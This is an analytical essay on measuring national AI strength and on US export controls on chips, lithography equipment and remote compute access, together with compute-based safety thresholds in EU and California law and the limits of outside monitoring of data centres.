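Indexes can disagree even on whether a country's lead is growing or shrinking. In Stanford's 2024 edition, which used data from 2023, the United States led China by 70.06 to 40.17. The lead grew from about 30 points to almost 42 in the next edition, though the new set of indicators could explain part of the increase. 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, reports that the American lead shrank over the same two years on an index that a Chinese state institute produced with Peking University. It fell from 22.02 points to 19.96, and then to 17.95 in 2025. That index uses 41 indicators, and China ranks first or second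 on 23 of them.

Both indices still rank the United States first and China second, as the Belfer Center does. The ranks of other countries vary much more from index to index. The Federal Reserve (2025) compared four international indices, of which two rate AI preparedness or government readiness and one covers innovation in general. France's position ranged from 4th to 22nd and Canada's from 6th to 18th. A rise of two places may therefore reflect only the choice of indicators.

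### Institutions as a missing input

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that national power in AI depends on data, computing hardware, talent and institutions. Institutions are the organisations that put the other three to use, especially armed forces and the agencies that buy technology for them. Two countries with the same chips and researchers could have very different military power if only one can buy software quickly, test it and change how its forces work.

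The history of the aircraft carrier supports him. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but it put naval aircraft under the Royal Air Force, which had other priorities. By the Second World War, the United States and Japan had better carrier aircraft and more experience using them in large numbers. Institutions can also prevent a government from using AI developed in its country. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. An index would have credited Google's chips and engineers to the United States whether or not Google renewed the contract.

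The Belfer Center gives institutions 5 percent of its AI score, split between its two smallest pillars. It measures them crudely, since each AI law a country passes raises its regulatory score, even if the law restricts AI. Yet Rosenbach and colleagues argue that European data protection rules make it harder to train large models and that Europe should improve its regulation. A scorecard from SCSP, an American think tank, includes a "National Leverage" category for how well a government uses policy and alliances to help its technology sector.

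It is hard to improve much on adding up the inputs, because good institutions are easiest to recognise after they have succeeded. The same problem arises with companies, since outsiders could blame Meta's management for its trouble with Llama 4 only after the models had disappointed. An analyst who infers good institutions from good results and then uses those institutions to predict results is arguing in a circle.

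### Invention and diffusion

Ding came to think that a country's lead in invention matters less than how widely it uses new technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with uses across the economy, such as electricity, shift the balance of power only as many industries adopt them. Adoption takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers. Schneider and Mittelsteadt, in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, quote his observation that electricity took more than fifty years to transform manufacturing productivity, because factories had to change their layout and workers had to learn new skills.

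They also summarise his comparison of the United States and Germany in the late 19th century. Germany made more of the breakthroughs in chemistry, but America trained more chemical engineers and applied the discoveries in more industries. An index of inventions from that time would have ranked Germany higher, although America's economy went on to grow much larger.

The Belfer Center's index gives adoption no weight, so if Ding is right, it leaves out the most important factor. Rosenbach, the index's lead author, seems to agree about adoption. In *US, China and Europe*, he and Giannone write that the country that builds AI into its state and economy will win in AI, not the one with the most patents.

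Including adoption is not straightforward either, because sources disagree about where China stands. In a 2019 comparison of AI by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, the United States led overall but China led in adoption. In a 2023 article covering technology in general, Ding found that China ranked about 14th on average on measures of innovation and about 47th on measures of diffusion. *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece from the trade publication Fierce Network, ranks China first and the United States tenth because it is meant to measure the whole AI economy.

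In 2023, Schneider and Mittelsteadt used Ding's work to argue that American policy should prioritize diffusion over keeping a technical lead, which they expected to fade. They were partly right about methods, as DeepSeek's models show, but too pessimistic about hardware. They thought China was perhaps a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's. Huawei's 2026 chip is still slower than Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022.

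The main reply to Ding is that some uses of AI don't need to spread through the economy to matter. An agency whose model finds software flaws better than any other can break into a rival's networks even if most businesses in its own country have barely changed. Codebreaking in the Second World War worked this way, and its value depended on secrecy. A developer can also use its best model for its own research, as Anthropic does, and extend its lead before customers get access. Rosenbach and Giannone compare AI's strategic importance to that of nuclear deterrence, which never depended on widespread industrial use of nuclear technology.

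The strength of this reply depends on how long a lead lasts and what the leader can do in that time. One estimate puts the American lead over DeepSeek at eight months, which is too short to reorganise an economy but could be long enough for a cyberattack. It could also be long enough for the leader to widen the gap, if AI speeds up research as much as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests. Ding's argument is stronger when applied to economic growth over several decades, because a rival that adopts the technology well has time to catch up.

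To assess long-run growth, an analyst would count the firms that use AI productively and the engineers who can install it. For an early military or research advantage, the computing power and models of the strongest single developer matter more than the national total, so an analyst would learn very little by adding seven European countries together.

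## Restricting and watching the inputs: a 2020 assessment and what followed

Governments count AI inputs partly to decide which ones to keep from rivals. Their main tool is the export control, a rule that makes companies get a licence before they send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), a CSET report, assessed how well such controls would work on AI software, algorithms, data sets, chips and the machines that make chips. The report, published three months before OpenAI described GPT-3, advised the US government to start with the chip-making machines.

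### A verdict on each input

Flynn thought it pointless to restrict general-purpose AI software, the libraries that programmers use to build and train their own systems. He compared the libraries to a machine shop, where people make specialised tools. American companies gave them away because outsiders improved them for free and new employees arrived already knowing how to use them, so the companies had no reason to help a government stop people from copying them. Controls would also have burdened small firms most and made the United States less attractive to immigrants, who filled more than half of Silicon Valley's technology jobs. He rejected controls on untrained algorithms and most data for similar reasons.

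He was more positive about trained systems with one use, such as surveillance, and about data with military value. Their makers make money selling them and already try to prevent copying. But existing rules on munitions and police equipment covered most of them, so he saw little need for new rules.

Flynn put chip-making equipment first because it is easy to define and track and very hard to copy. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied 94 percent of this equipment. One firm, ASML, made only a few dozen of its most advanced lithography machines a year, at $116 million each, and could not keep up with orders. Such large and rare machines are difficult to smuggle, and a country would need decades of experience to build its own.

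He advised against broad controls on chips until the equipment for making them was also controlled. A ban on chips alone would give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and they could still buy the machines they needed to serve it. His example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors, its builders used a Chinese design, and it was the world's fastest supercomputer for two years.

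This example is weaker than it looks. Flynn dates the ban to 2016, but the government refused Intel a licence in April 2015. TaihuLight topped the rankings only 14 months later, which is too little time to design a processor and build a supercomputer around it. A Chinese supercomputer from 2011 had already used an earlier processor from the same family, so the ban probably helped a project that was well under way.

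### Why hardware is easier to control than the other inputs

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues gave a more general argument for concentrating on hardware. They named four properties that make an input easier to govern, and found that computing power has all of them:

- It is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment.
- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.
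- It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and links.
- Its supply is concentrated, because TSMC makes most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML sells.

They rated the other inputs and the finished model in the same way:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
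| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, but they fit what has happened. Outsiders took years to notice Anthropic's pirated books. Published algorithms are even harder to control. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s.

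A government can find many researchers through their publications and can refuse them visas, but it can't easily measure their skill, and in a free country it has limited power over where they work. But the United States has restricted talent in one narrow case, through October 2022 rules that barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

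Few companies can train a frontier model, but a thief can copy a finished one and run it on relatively little hardware. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that to prevent the worst harms, governments need to regulate how people use models and also oversee development, when a model still depends on thousands of chips in one place.

### American rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. It now rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

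- TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number
- For an H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The main steps were these:

- October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of chips with a rating of 4,800 or more and fast links to other chips, along with equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose slower links kept it within the limits.
- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of link speed, which ended sales of the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a rating of about 2,370. Japan and the Netherlands had by then added their own controls on equipment.
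- December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment.
- January 2025: BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled the parameters of some closed models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.
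- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200. BIS now considers each application. The limit is a TPP of 21,000, well below the roughly 40,000 of a GB200.
- November 2026: BIS extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

The January 2026 rule caps a chip's total shipments to China at half the number shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. An American laboratory also has to test samples from each shipment.

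Until November, Chinese companies could generally rent chips in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from November 19 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned customers are exempt. It formally cancels most of the January 2025 framework, including its control on model parameters.

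The new limit is fairly low:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H100s

A cluster of 758 H100s would be about three quarters the size of the one that trained Olmo 3. Running at 30 percent of peak speed, it would take 16 months to pretrain DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so a developer that wanted to train such a model abroad would almost certainly need more chips.

A rule that extends restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates is on hold until January 10, 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The proposed MATCH Act, which was still a bill in Congress on December 4, would stop ASML from selling or servicing chip-making machines in China. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published that day by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reported that Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten had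 called the bill "extremely unwise".

### What the controls achieved

The evidence on hardware mostly supports Flynn's view of equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips will have the power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's chips will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

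Memory is the tightest limit. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips probably use slower memory, and another third depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. By then the weakness of each chip will matter more. The controls keep the best lithography machines from SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors and fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does.

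China's factories were already behind in 2022, so the controls did not cause the whole gap. But Huawei's best chip in 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, which suggests Huawei preferred foreign parts when it could get them. For its 2026 chip, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei switched to smaller processors, probably because larger ones made by SMIC would have had too many defects.

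*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis in favour of the controls, tested its case by assuming that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate. It calculated that Huawei would still produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make 800,000 chips, so the case holds up even though Huawei did much better than most people expected.

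There is also good evidence that the controls have limits. In 2023, SMIC made an advanced chip for a Huawei phone, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded from it that China had narrowed the gap in manufacturing despite the restrictions. SMIC had used older ASML machines and exposed some layers of the chip several times, which works but is slow and wasteful. Chinese companies also bought as much equipment as they could, accounting for almost half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024.

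The controls have affected Chinese models less than Chinese chips. An American government test put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, though DeepSeek did not have enough chips to serve it widely. Its earlier V3 and R1 models are weaker evidence that the controls failed because, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out, DeepSeek built them with H800s, which the 2022 rules still allowed.

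Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips. The controls have clearly reduced how much computing power these developers can use, but have had much less effect on the quality of their best models, partly because DeepSeek and others became very efficient. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can slow and disrupt China's progress but not stop it.

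The United States restricted chips and equipment together in 2022, so it never fully tested Flynn's warning about restricting chips alone. China is replacing foreign chips with its own, as he expected, but limits on equipment and memory have kept production low.

His assumption that each trained system would do a single narrow task has held up less well, since a general-purpose language model can write software, summarise documents and look for ways to break into a network. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how Anthropic, unable to quickly separate foreign users from American ones, switched the models off for everyone. This shows that a government can restrict a trained model as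 long as the developer keeps it on its own servers. The government could not have recalled an open-weight model in the same way.

### Laws that apply above a certain amount of compute

Some governments use training compute to decide which developers have to follow safety rules. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

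California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Their developers must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it with the 6ND rule before training starts. But similar models can fall on different sides of a compute threshold. V4-Pro's pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 percent below the European threshold. The EU also counts post-training, so the total was probably above it. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek rated on par with V4-Pro before post-training, took 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, so its post-training could have used more compute than its pretraining without bringing the total up to the threshold.

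This is an effect of algorithmic progress. If C is the compute that a given ability needs today and g is the yearly gain in efficiency:

- Compute needed after t years = C ÷ g^t

Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and that efficiency improves threefold a year:

| Years later | Compute needed (FLOP) | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | $187 million |
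| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $62 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $21 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $7 million |

The costs assume H100s at $2 an hour, running at 30 percent of their peak rate. California's threshold would start to miss new models with this ability almost immediately, and the European one after 2.1 years. The European threshold would last 3.3 years at the lower estimate of efficiency growth (twofold a year) and one year at the upper estimate (tenfold a year).

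Larger budgets have the opposite effect. If a developer's training runs grow fivefold a year, they go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 months, and a fixed threshold then covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. A regulator has to keep raising the threshold to cover only the leading models, but has to keep lowering it to cover models with a particular ability. The European Commission can change its threshold and can also classify a model below it as a systemic risk if the model's abilities justify it.

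Some models could be dangerous with far less compute. Sastry and colleagues warn about narrow systems, such as specialised military ones, that no threshold for general-purpose models would cover. A compute threshold is most useful for deciding which models to examine closely, and tests can then show how dangerous they are.

### What an outside monitor can see

An outsider can follow chips through company revenue and customs records, and large data centres through satellite images, building permits and power supplies. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres in the world had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. With the 1,453 watts that Epoch AI allows for each H100 and its supporting equipment, one of that size could hold:

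- 100 million watts ÷ 1,453 = 69,000 H100s

At 30 percent of their peak rate, these would take about two months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP and less than six days to perform 10²⁵. A satellite image can therefore show that a site is large enough to train a model covered by either law, but not whether anyone has trained one there, because the chips might be used to recommend videos or serve customers instead. Some sites could also be underground or inside other industrial buildings, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

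Monitoring from outside works much less well for the November rule on remote access. The 758 H100s it allows would need only 1.1 megawatts, about a hundredth of those large sites' capacity. A Chinese customer could rent several times the limit in an ordinary data centre without changing how the building looks. BIS has to rely on the operator to know who its customers are and who owns them, and a customer can conceal its identity by renting through a company registered elsewhere.

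*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of export controls. They depend on a government being able to check how buyers use chips after a sale, notice when chips move through a third country, and stop banned companies from renting chips or combining many weaker ones, but they provide no means of doing any of this.

Company reports fill some of the gaps. OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity, and the EU requires developers to notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold. Exporters who apply to sell H200s to China have to list the remote users in China and several other countries. But much of this information reaches only the government, and companies can withhold or delay the rest. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the key evidence from METR's published assessment.

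Sastry and colleagues suggest a register of AI chips, compulsory reports from cloud companies about large training runs, and ways to check what kind of work a chip is doing without revealing the data. These measures would help a regulator find large training runs, but would reveal much less about a developer's methods, the quality of its staff, or a small model trained on a larger model's outputs.

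### Cost, evasion and lost research

Controls cost exporters money that they could spend on research. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in one quarter of 2025, when the US government temporarily stopped sales of the H20 to China. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation. Nvidia could also sell nearly all its advanced chips to other buyers, but ASML would find China harder to replace, so the study offers the Dutch government little reassurance.

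Evasion is also common. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had three quarters of the computing power that Huawei will produce in 2026. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips.

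The usual reply is that controls can work even if some smuggling continues, because smugglers charge more and deliver less than Nvidia would. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China's domestic supply, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. This answers the objection if the aim is to keep China's total computing power small, but a single Chinese developer might need only a small part of the smuggled chips to train a strong model.

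Some critics go further and argue that shortages help Chinese developers by forcing them to work more efficiently. DeepSeek's engineering supports this to some extent, but its engineers would probably have wanted to save money anyway. Developers with more chips can also copy the methods it publishes. The controls have more clearly encouraged China's chip industry. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. This could eventually end American influence over China's chip supply, but Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to catch up before 2030.

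Flynn's worries about lost research apply mainly to controls on software and models. A ban on selling a lithography machine does not stop an American researcher from publishing a paper or working with a Chinese colleague. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, by contrast, covered foreigners living in the United States, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that allies should respond by negotiating guaranteed access, running models on their own hardware and keeping open-weight models as a backup. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so an American restriction meant to protect a lead could cause allies to use more Chinese technology.

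Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets, and could give whoever controls the chips too much power. They would exempt small-scale computing, including most university research, and have governments review the limits regularly. That exemption becomes harder to defend as efficiency improves, because a dangerous model may eventually need no more computing than an ordinary research project.
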